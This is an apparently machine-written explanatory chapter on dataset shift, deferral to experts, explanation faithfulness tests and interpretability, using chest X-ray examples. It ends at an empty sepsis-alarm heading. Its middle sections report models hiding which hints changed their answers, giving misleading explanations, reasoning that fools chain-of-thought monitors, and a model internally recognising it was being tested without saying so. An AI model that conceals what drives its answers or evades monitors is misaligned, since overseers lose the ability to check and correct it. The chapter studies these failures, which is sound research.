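Whether a change in the data counts as covariate shift or label shift can depend on where the labels came from. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems where the input determines the label, and "label shift" only for problems where the label determines the input. Diagnosis is usually a label shift problem, since disease causes symptoms. But Castro and colleagues point out that when a doctor assigns the label by looking at the image, the image causes the label.

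Covariate shift can cause errors even though the right answer for each film stays the same, because the network learned an approximation that was good where it had many examples. If the training data included no infants' chests, there is no guarantee that the network's output on one will be right. *From Adults to Children* (2026), which tests chest X-ray models across age groups, notes that age can affect both how the images look and which findings occur in them.

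A change of scanner is a common example of covariate shift, listed in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). The change is worse for a network that relies on traces of the portable scanner, because the relation it learned between scanner and disease can change too. Suppose 80% of portable films showed pneumonia at the original hospital, but only 10% do at a clinic that uses a portable scanner for everybody. The accuracy of the rule "portable means pneumonia" on these films then falls from 80% to 10%. A radiologist who looks at the lung may not notice any difference, because the relation between the lung and the disease is the same in both places.

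### How a drop in prevalence changes what an alarm means

Label shift can make a model's alarms less trustworthy even when the model itself doesn't change. For example, a classifier that flags 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity) might be used on 1,000 patients in each of two places.

| | Hospital ward, 30% ill | Screening clinic, 5% ill |
|---|---|---|
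| Ill and flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Healthy and flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Chance that a flagged patient is ill | 79% | 32% |
| Chance that a cleared patient is ill | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

A radiologist who moves from the ward to the clinic should trust the system's positive results much less and its negative results slightly more, but the accuracy figure doesn't show this.

Rarer conditions are even harder to detect reliably. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, scored at a realistic ratio of 100 normal images to each abnormal one. Several of the 11 teams' methods separated the two groups well, but for most methods, only a small share of alarms were correct. At that ratio, a detector that catches 90% of the abnormal images must raise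 false alarms on fewer than 1% of the normal ones for at least half its alarms to be correct.

If the hospital knows the new prevalence, and nothing else has changed, it can repair the scores with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (new odds of illness ÷ old odds of illness)

On the ward, where 30% of patients are ill, a calibrated score of 0.93 means the odds that a patient is ill are about 13 to 1. Moving to a setting where 5% are ill multiplies those odds by 0.123, which gives about 1.6 to 1, or a score of 0.62.

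The prevalence might come from an epidemiological study. Unlabelled films from the clinic alone can't determine it, because different combinations of features and labels can produce exactly the same collection of inputs (Tasche, 2023). Somebody has to assume what kind of shift occurred, and a wrong assumption can do harm. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026), a new scanner distorted a model's outputs on cell images. Methods that assumed only the prevalence had changed amplified the error because they based their estimates on those outputs.

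### A bound on the error in a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a guarantee that allows for shift. For any yes-or-no classifier h in the set the developer could have trained,

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + D + λ

D measures the distance between the two populations. For any two classifiers in the set, we can compare how often they disagree on old cases with how often they disagree on new ones. D is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs. The last term, λ, measures how well a single classifier can suit both populations. It is the sum of h*'s error on old cases and its error on new cases, where h* is the classifier with the smallest such sum.

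The bound holds because h can be wrong on a new film only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on new films at most D more often than on old ones, and on old films they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. If the old error is 5%, D is 10% and λ is 4%, the error on new films is at most 19%.

A hospital can seldom calculate this sum. The vendor may publish the old error, but estimating D requires films from both populations, and hospitals rarely have the vendor's. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate this kind of distance without labels, by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most sets of functions, so they use approximations. If a new scanner leaves a visible trace, a flexible network can separate the two sets of films almost perfectly.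 D then comes close to 100%, and the bound no longer rules out any error rate, though the real error might still be small.

λ is worse, because it needs labels from both populations. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls it usually intractable to compute and notes that earlier work had assumed it was negligible. Under concept shift it can be large, because no single model can satisfy two definitions of pneumonia. And a hospital with enough labelled films of its own to estimate λ has no need of the bound, since it could measure the classifier's error on those films directly.

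### What labels leave out

New labels are also the main way to tell a learned system what people want, and they carry very little information. In Vapnik's model of learning, the supervisor returns only an answer for each input. A set of 100,000 yes-or-no labels holds at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, about as much as 2,000 words of plain text.

Labels leave out the expert's reasons. If the portable scanner had produced all the pneumonia films and no others, the labels would fit "look at the lung" and "look for the scanner mark" equally well. A radiologist could explain the difference in one sentence, but labels can convey it only through films where the two rules give different answers, such as a film of a healthy patient from the portable scanner. Somebody has to think of collecting those films. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) criticize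 the usual approach for assuming that people like being "efficient labeling machines", and review methods that accept richer advice, such as logical rules or a choice of relevant features.

Labels are also stand-ins for what the hospital wants to know. Castro and colleagues give the example of a network trained on tumour outlines that radiologists drew by hand. The network learns to reproduce the radiologists' outlines, which may differ from the true anatomy. When labels come from radiologists' reports, the radiologist may have based the diagnosis on a blood test, so the network has to learn an answer that the image may not show.

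When developers combine several opinions into one label, they erase any disagreement. Suppose three of five radiologists see pneumonia on an X-ray. If the developers keep all five answers, the loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.6. If they keep only the majority's answer, the loss is lowest at 1, so training pushes the network toward certainty on an X-ray that divided the experts. Even an output of 0.6 doesn't show whether the two dissenters were trainees or the only specialists in infants.

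Training a chatbot on human ratings has the same problems. The network that predicts the ratings commonly gives each reply a score r, fitted to people's choices with the formula

P(a rater prefers reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60% of raters prefer a short reply and 40% a detailed one, the short reply scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then favours the short reply even for users who would prefer the detailed one. A rater's choice doesn't record whether they liked the reply because it was accurate or because it was polite. Training also treats approval as a proxy for truth, although a rater who can't check the dose of a medicine may prefer whichever reply sounds surer. The raters and their questions are themselves a sample from some population, so the independence assumption also applies to them.

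### The levers a user holds

*Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes ten ways to build human feedback into a learned system. Four of them cover most of the options that users themselves have.

| Lever | What it changes | Speed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | The cut-off for all cases | Immediate | Until the cases change |
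| Rejecting an output, or having the model defer | Who decides a single case | Immediate | For that case only |
| Relabelling and retraining | The weights, and so all later outputs | Slow | Until the next retraining or shift |
| Giving instructions | Replies written with that text in view | Immediate | While the text stays in the input |

The best threshold depends on the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Flagging a film with probability p of pneumonia makes sense when p × (harm of a miss) exceeds (1 − p) × (harm of a false alarm). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag everything above 0.1. This rule works only if the scores are calibrated. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that a change in prevalence calls for recalibration and can invalidate a tuned cut-off. A threshold also can't change the order of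 the scores. If the network gives a sick infant 0.2 and a healthy adult 0.4, any cut-off that catches the infant also flags the adult.

Even when a hospital retrains its classifier, a single correction has little influence, because one relabelled film among 100,000 carries a hundred-thousandth of the weight in the average loss. Developers can give local films more weight by minimising α × (error on local films) + (1 − α) × (error on the original films). Ben-David and colleagues showed that the best α depends on how much the two populations differ and how many films come from each. Andersen and Maalej caution that retraining can be expensive and have unintended side effects.

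The corrections may be a skewed sample. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe this problem in lending, where a bank can't train its next model on applicants the old one rejected. Similarly, if radiologists check only the films the classifier flags, they will correct its false alarms but never label the cases it missed.

An X-ray classifier that accepts only images can't be given instructions. Of the ways to control a chatbot, instructions come closest to letting people say what they want and why, and a company can attach the same instruction to every conversation. But training determines how the chatbot responds to an instruction, so an instruction can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. Andersen and Maalej note that finding wording that works may take several rounds of rewriting.

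### When the model should pass a case on

Deferral needs a rule for choosing the cases. Let c(x) be the probability that the model's answer to case x is right, and m(x) the probability that the person's answer would be. If the model answers, the expected error is 1 − c(x). If the person answers, it is 1 − m(x). Choosing the smaller error in every case gives the smallest average error, so the model should defer whenever

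c(x) ≤ m(x)

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) states this rule and gives a loss function that yields it when minimized, so a network can learn when to defer from examples of the expert's decisions. The hospital can add a fee for the expert's time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) generalizes the rule to several experts by sending each case to whoever has the lowest expected loss, including the fee.

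Suppose 90% of patients are adults and 10% are infants. The model is right on 95% of adults and 70% of infants, while the radiologist is right on 90% of adults and 88% of infants. Overall, the model alone is right on 92.5% of patients and the radiologist alone on 89.8%. If the model handles the adults and passes the infants to the radiologist, the pair is right on 94.3%.

A fixed confidence cut-off is a special case of the rule. Deferring on films with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 means deferring whenever the model's confidence is below 70%, which is best only if the radiologist would be right 70% of the time on every film. If the radiologist is right 90% of the time, the model should defer on every film with a score between 0.1 and 0.9. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes this kind of deferral, which the user can impose on a finished model with any cut-off, from an "I don't know" answer, which the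 model has to learn in training. A hospital therefore controls when the model defers, but not when it answers "I don't know".

In practice nobody knows c(x), so the rule uses the model's stated confidence instead. For example, a model might report 93% confidence on each of 100 films from a new scanner but get only 60 right, while the radiologist would get 90 right. Because 93% is higher than 90%, the rule leaves all the films to the model, which makes 40 errors where the radiologist would have made 10. Raising the cut-off to 95% would send these films to the radiologist, but the hospital has no reason to raise it unless it already knows about the problem.

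Researchers have found such failures in real models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that satellite-image models made confident errors on data unlike their training data, and that deferral could not catch them. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, added noise to photographs of the eye and found that one system trained to defer was handing off cases it would have got right. Most methods that measured the model's uncertainty separately did better. Deferral can also protect patients but save little work. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), a policy fixed on one dataset sent 84% of the images in another to radiologists.

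A hospital could add a detector that flags films unlike the training data, but *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) points out that such a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs without showing whether the model's risk estimates are still useful for them. Until someone has labelled enough films from the new scanner to check those estimates, the cautious choice is to send all the scanner's films to a radiologist.

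## Tests of whether explanations match what the model does

A hospital can check a classifier's confidence scores against X-rays labelled with whether the patient had pneumonia, but nobody has a similar record of the true reasons for a network's outputs. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing the model or its input in a way that should affect a faithful explanation and checking whether the explanation changes.

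### Attribution maps from scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time starting nearest the output, and redrew the attribution maps at each stage. A map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially as the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the upper layers were randomised. Some methods also gave similar maps for a network trained on correct labels and one trained on shuffled labels, even though the second network could only memorise its examples.

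The unchanging maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. On a chest X-ray, such a map would trace the ribs and the outline of the heart, and a radiologist could easily take it as evidence that the network had used the anatomy. Integrated Gradients has a milder version of this problem. Because its formula includes the pixel values directly, the shape of the image can appear in its map even when the slopes are noise.

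A method that fails this check can't be showing what the network learned, but one that passes may still attribute the output to the wrong pixels. To rank the methods that pass, researchers devised numerical measures of faithfulness. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared these measures on tables of data and found that they disagree, so users still can't tell which explanation is the most faithful.

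### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a chatbot's explanation of its own answer by adding something to the prompt that is likely to change the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Often the chain of thought instead contains an argument for B on its merits.

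In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this test to work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. The best-known results came in 2025, when Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint.

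The models mentioned these hints at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints about which answer somebody favours and 35.5% for hints that appeal to consistency.

A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it when they answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

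These percentages also depend on who or what does the scoring. A chain of thought may repeat the professor's opinion without indicating that it mattered, and scorers have to decide whether that counts as acknowledging the hint. Young reports that three automatic scoring methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. On hints about somebody's preferred answer, some of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore come entirely from the scoring.

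A more basic problem is that the test only works on models that follow the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In an online summary, they write that Claude Opus 4 was beginning to ignore the hints reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its report on that model, Anthropic conceded that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The signal has not vanished everywhere, as Young's 29% shows. Even where it has, a model that ignores a clumsy hint may still leave what does influence it out of its explanations.

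Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and a systematic preference for yes would explain two yes answers better than either argument does. Mayne and colleagues expect this test to become uninformative too, since better models make fewer such errors.

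### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't depend on the model making mistakes. They began with what people use explanations for. If a model explains that it judged a patient free of heart disease because the patient is young, a reader will expect a different answer for an otherwise identical patient who is old. A faithful explanation should make such predictions more accurate. The test has four steps:

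1. The model under test answers a yes-or-no question about a case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, which differs in at most two features.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both cases and the answer to the original one. It predicts how the tested model will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The tested model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

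The score is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 33%. A score of 100% means every prediction is right with the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations make predictions worse. Dividing by the possible gain matters because similar cases usually get the same answer, so predictors do well even without explanations.

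The choice of new cases also matters. Earlier tests inserted random words or let a model generate variations, which can produce medically inconsistent patient records. Cases that differ too much from the original don't test the explanation. For example, a model may explain that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one, but this doesn't help predict what weight the model would give a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by using real records.

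One study tested 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. It used five models as predictors, including a few of the 18. Seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of cases each. Three datasets were medical, three concerned income, bank marketing and employees who might quit, and one contained moral dilemmas for a self-driving car.

Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). At best, they corrected about a third of the predictors' errors. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

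An explanation might help the predictor even without reflecting self-knowledge, because any sensible argument for an answer provides more information, regardless of its source. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
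|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the advantage is small. Other models' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so the predictors seem to have learned mostly the reasoning that any capable model would offer for that answer.

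### Explanations that mislead every reader

A minority of explanations are harmful, which the averages don't show. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the commercial models.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men by continuing straight and four women by swerving. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved. The men died both times, but the explanations never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way on this question.

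When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues think that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task. The data don't support the idea that explanations fail mostly by hiding prejudice.

NSG also varied by subject, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. A diabetes prediction can depend largely on the patient's glucose level, which is easy to state in an explanation. A moral dilemma about leaving a job has no comparable number, so people have less reason to expect a faithful explanation of the model's answer.

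The impossibility theorem ruled out a guarantee that feature attributions show how an output responds to a change. NSG measures how often written explanations do this in practice, but it is an average, so it offers no guarantee for a particular patient. It covers only yes-or-no questions and models with no obvious reason to conceal anything. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave open whether their results would hold for a model with an incentive to misreport its reasons.

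### Why the metrics disagree

NSG can fall without any change in the quality of the explanations. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to reason in fewer words, which makes them cheaper to run. NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Changes in NSG correlated much more strongly with changes in the models' consistency (0.87) than with changes in the length of their reasoning (0.46), which suggests that the falls were not mainly due to shorter reasoning leaving things out.

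Before further training, one of the models, Olmo3-7B, predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. Its chain of thought named glucose as the deciding factor, and its NSG on this task was 76.7%. After one kind of training, it still cited glucose but predicted diabetes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose, and its NSG fell to 11.8%. When a model answers the same question differently on different runs, no explanation can make it fully predictable. This inconsistency is a fault in the model for anyone who depends on its answers, whether or not the explanation is also considered faulty.

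Other metrics measure whether the written reasoning contributes to the answer. Researchers cut the chain of thought short, insert a mistake or replace the text with dots, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model did not need the text. One problem is that a model that corrects the inserted mistake will keep its answer, and so scores as unfaithful. A newer approach instead alters the model's weights to remove the knowledge used in one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes.

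In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to do better on one of these metrics also improves its results on the others, as it would if they all measured the same thing. Across three models, training on one text-altering metric improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second, when unrelated metrics would improve together about half the time. Training on the forgetting metric improved the other kinds of metric more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture different properties, and that a gain on only one can mislead. They left out hint tests because the results depend so much on how researchers decide that a model has acknowledged the hint.

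Faithfulness metrics can give wrong results. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models when other evidence had already shown which was more faithful. A metric based on how much the answer changes when the chain of thought is removed clearly distinguished the two models but ranked the less faithful one higher. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) checked metrics against people's judgements of reasoning traces and found that detection fails when the models' answers are wrong, which is when users most need it.

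A better way to check a metric is to test it on cases where the correct answer is known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava edit models to produce pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not. For example, if a researcher changes a fact stored in a model, an explanation citing the new fact is faithful and one citing the old fact is not. A sound metric should score the faithful explanation higher. This reduces guesswork, but only for the kinds of reasoning that researchers know how to edit.

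Until the metrics agree, calling a model's reasoning "faithful" means little unless the writer names the test. Consistent with this evidence, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends using chains of thought to communicate, but not treating them as sufficient for interpretability without further checks.

### Reasoning that a monitor can use

Many developers care more about whether a chain of thought helps them catch bad behaviour than about whether it is faithful. A monitor is a person or another model that reads the reasoning and looks for a particular problem, such as flattery or a security flaw. A monitor can find the problem even when the reasoning leaves out much of what drove the answer, and can miss a problem that the reasoning describes in full.

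*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second kind of failure. Models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged the analyses. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It graded 42% of one model's analyses correctly, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Across the three models tested, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong. In one of the wrong analyses, the tested model wrote that a hidden character would make a program run out of memory space, which sounds plausible but is false. Faithful reasoning could not have prevented the jury's failure, because the jury was unable to check the argument.

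Li and colleagues also report a monitor that correctly identified the cases in which a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success didn't show that the reasoning was useful. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to find a compact mechanism behind the behaviour, which left the faithfulness of the reasoning unsettled.

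The evidence on monitoring is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect when a model was influenced by a user's political leanings or a colleague's mistaken diagnosis. Shortening the model's reasoning mostly didn't make detection harder, since a model can acknowledge an influence in a single sentence, but very heavy shortening sometimes did. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks meant to be difficult for monitors, in which the reasoning omits or misrepresents what drove the behaviour. Both leading models and human reviewers often did no better than chance on them. Because the tasks were chosen for their difficulty, this result doesn't show how often monitors fail in general.

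### From neurons to readable text

Another way to check an explanation is to look inside the network. An activation is the number that a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, produces for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation, but it is hard to work out what the activations mean.

Researchers first hoped to label neurons one at a time. By 2023 this looked unworkable, because many neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron had turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The leading theory was superposition, which holds that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept across many neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers trained a second network, called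 a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, and people or models then label the features. The autoencoder only approximates the original network, so an easily interpreted feature may belong to the approximation rather than to the network itself.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that evidence was misread. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately because they can do different jobs. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

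Many apparent mixtures make sense in light of how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Other work supports parts of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computation can be described about as compactly with neurons as with a sparse autoencoder. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that neurons are active on few inputs, easy to describe briefly and predictable.

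Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reached a similar view. According to the summary in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), it found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adjusting a model's activity along those neurons' output directions changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This is stronger evidence than a convincing description, because a wrong description would not have predicted the effect.

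A model's answer may be hard to understand even when its individual neurons are understandable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, but it means that a complete account of one answer from a large model would involve a great many jobs.

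Some newer tools translate activations into text instead of examining individual parts of the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes a set of activations in text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information in them. The training does not require the description to be literally true, so the researchers compared their findings with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not written this.

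Such tools are becoming more important because written reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to explain networks completely, but now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. It uses translations of internal activity in monitors for its deployed models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

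### What a user can check

Nearly all of these methods need access that users lack. Randomising weights or reading activations requires having the weights, which the makers of the leading chatbots don't release. Users may not even see the full chain of thought. Li and colleagues point out that a company may show a summary instead, which can leave out hesitations and corrections that a careful reader would want, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

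Some tools are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained translators for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, link to a web page where anyone can see which concepts an open Qwen model represents partway through its computation. These tools are useful to outside researchers, and to a hospital that runs an open model and employs someone who can interpret the results. They are less useful to a person using a commercial chatbot, because they describe a different model.

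The prediction test is the easiest for users to adopt. Suppose a chatbot advises a 70-year-old to stop a medicine and gives age as the reason. The user can ask again in a new conversation, with only the age changed to 40, and see whether the advice changes. Asking each version several times helps, because models can be inconsistent. If the advice never changes, age was probably not the deciding factor. Like the repeated queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for classifiers, this tests only the facts that the user thinks to vary.

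People can also run a hint test on their own wording. Someone who asks a chatbot "I'm thinking of leaving my job, is that a good idea?" has already shown which answer they favour, and Young's results suggest that the reply may not mention the influence of that hint. They could ask again in a new conversation, as someone inclined to stay, to see whether the advice depends on the facts of the job or on how they asked.

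## Tests of models on new data, faulty labels and human corrections

An explanation can accurately describe what a model does even when the model is wrong about the patient. To measure how often models are wrong in conditions their makers didn't plan for, researchers have tested finished models on patients from other hospitals, checked the labels used to calculate accuracy, and entered human corrections to see how many outputs improved.

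### A pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a close counterpart to the portable scanner example in real data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

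A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sites, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. With the cut-off set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it flagged 77% of the Indiana patients who didn't have pneumonia, and only 1.3% of the patients it flagged had the disease.

The network had partly learned to tell where each film came from. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the films with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai film as more likely to show pneumonia than any NIH film, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

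Researchers call this shortcut learning, because the model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what its makers wanted it to detect. This shortcut was easy for a network to learn. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital a film came from, it was right on more than 99.9% of films from both hospitals. One clue was the metal token that technicians put in the corner of the film to mark left and right, which differed between hospitals. But cropping the corners would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% confidence.

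The score dropped from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana mostly because the first figure was too high. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone. Recognising the hospital doesn't help to rank patients who all come from the same one. A radiologist works in one hospital at a time, so a radiologist at either place would have seen worse performance than 0.931 suggested.

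To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients. In every group 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at those two | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
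| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a film's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network performed on new films from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it performed on films from Indiana. The researchers changed only the prevalence of pneumonia, so the experiment is good evidence that prevalence caused the changes in performance. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because only 39 films there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

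A model can still learn shortcuts when a hospital trains it only on its own X-rays. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency X-rays in inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

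Testing at other hospitals doesn't catch every shortcut either. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that detects the tube rather than the collapsed lung could do well at every hospital that uses these tubes but miss untreated patients, who still need the diagnosis.

Performance can also differ between sets of patients from one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a COVID-19 classifier with an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays collected up to February 2021. Its AUC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to January 2022.

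### Two versions of a sepsis alarm

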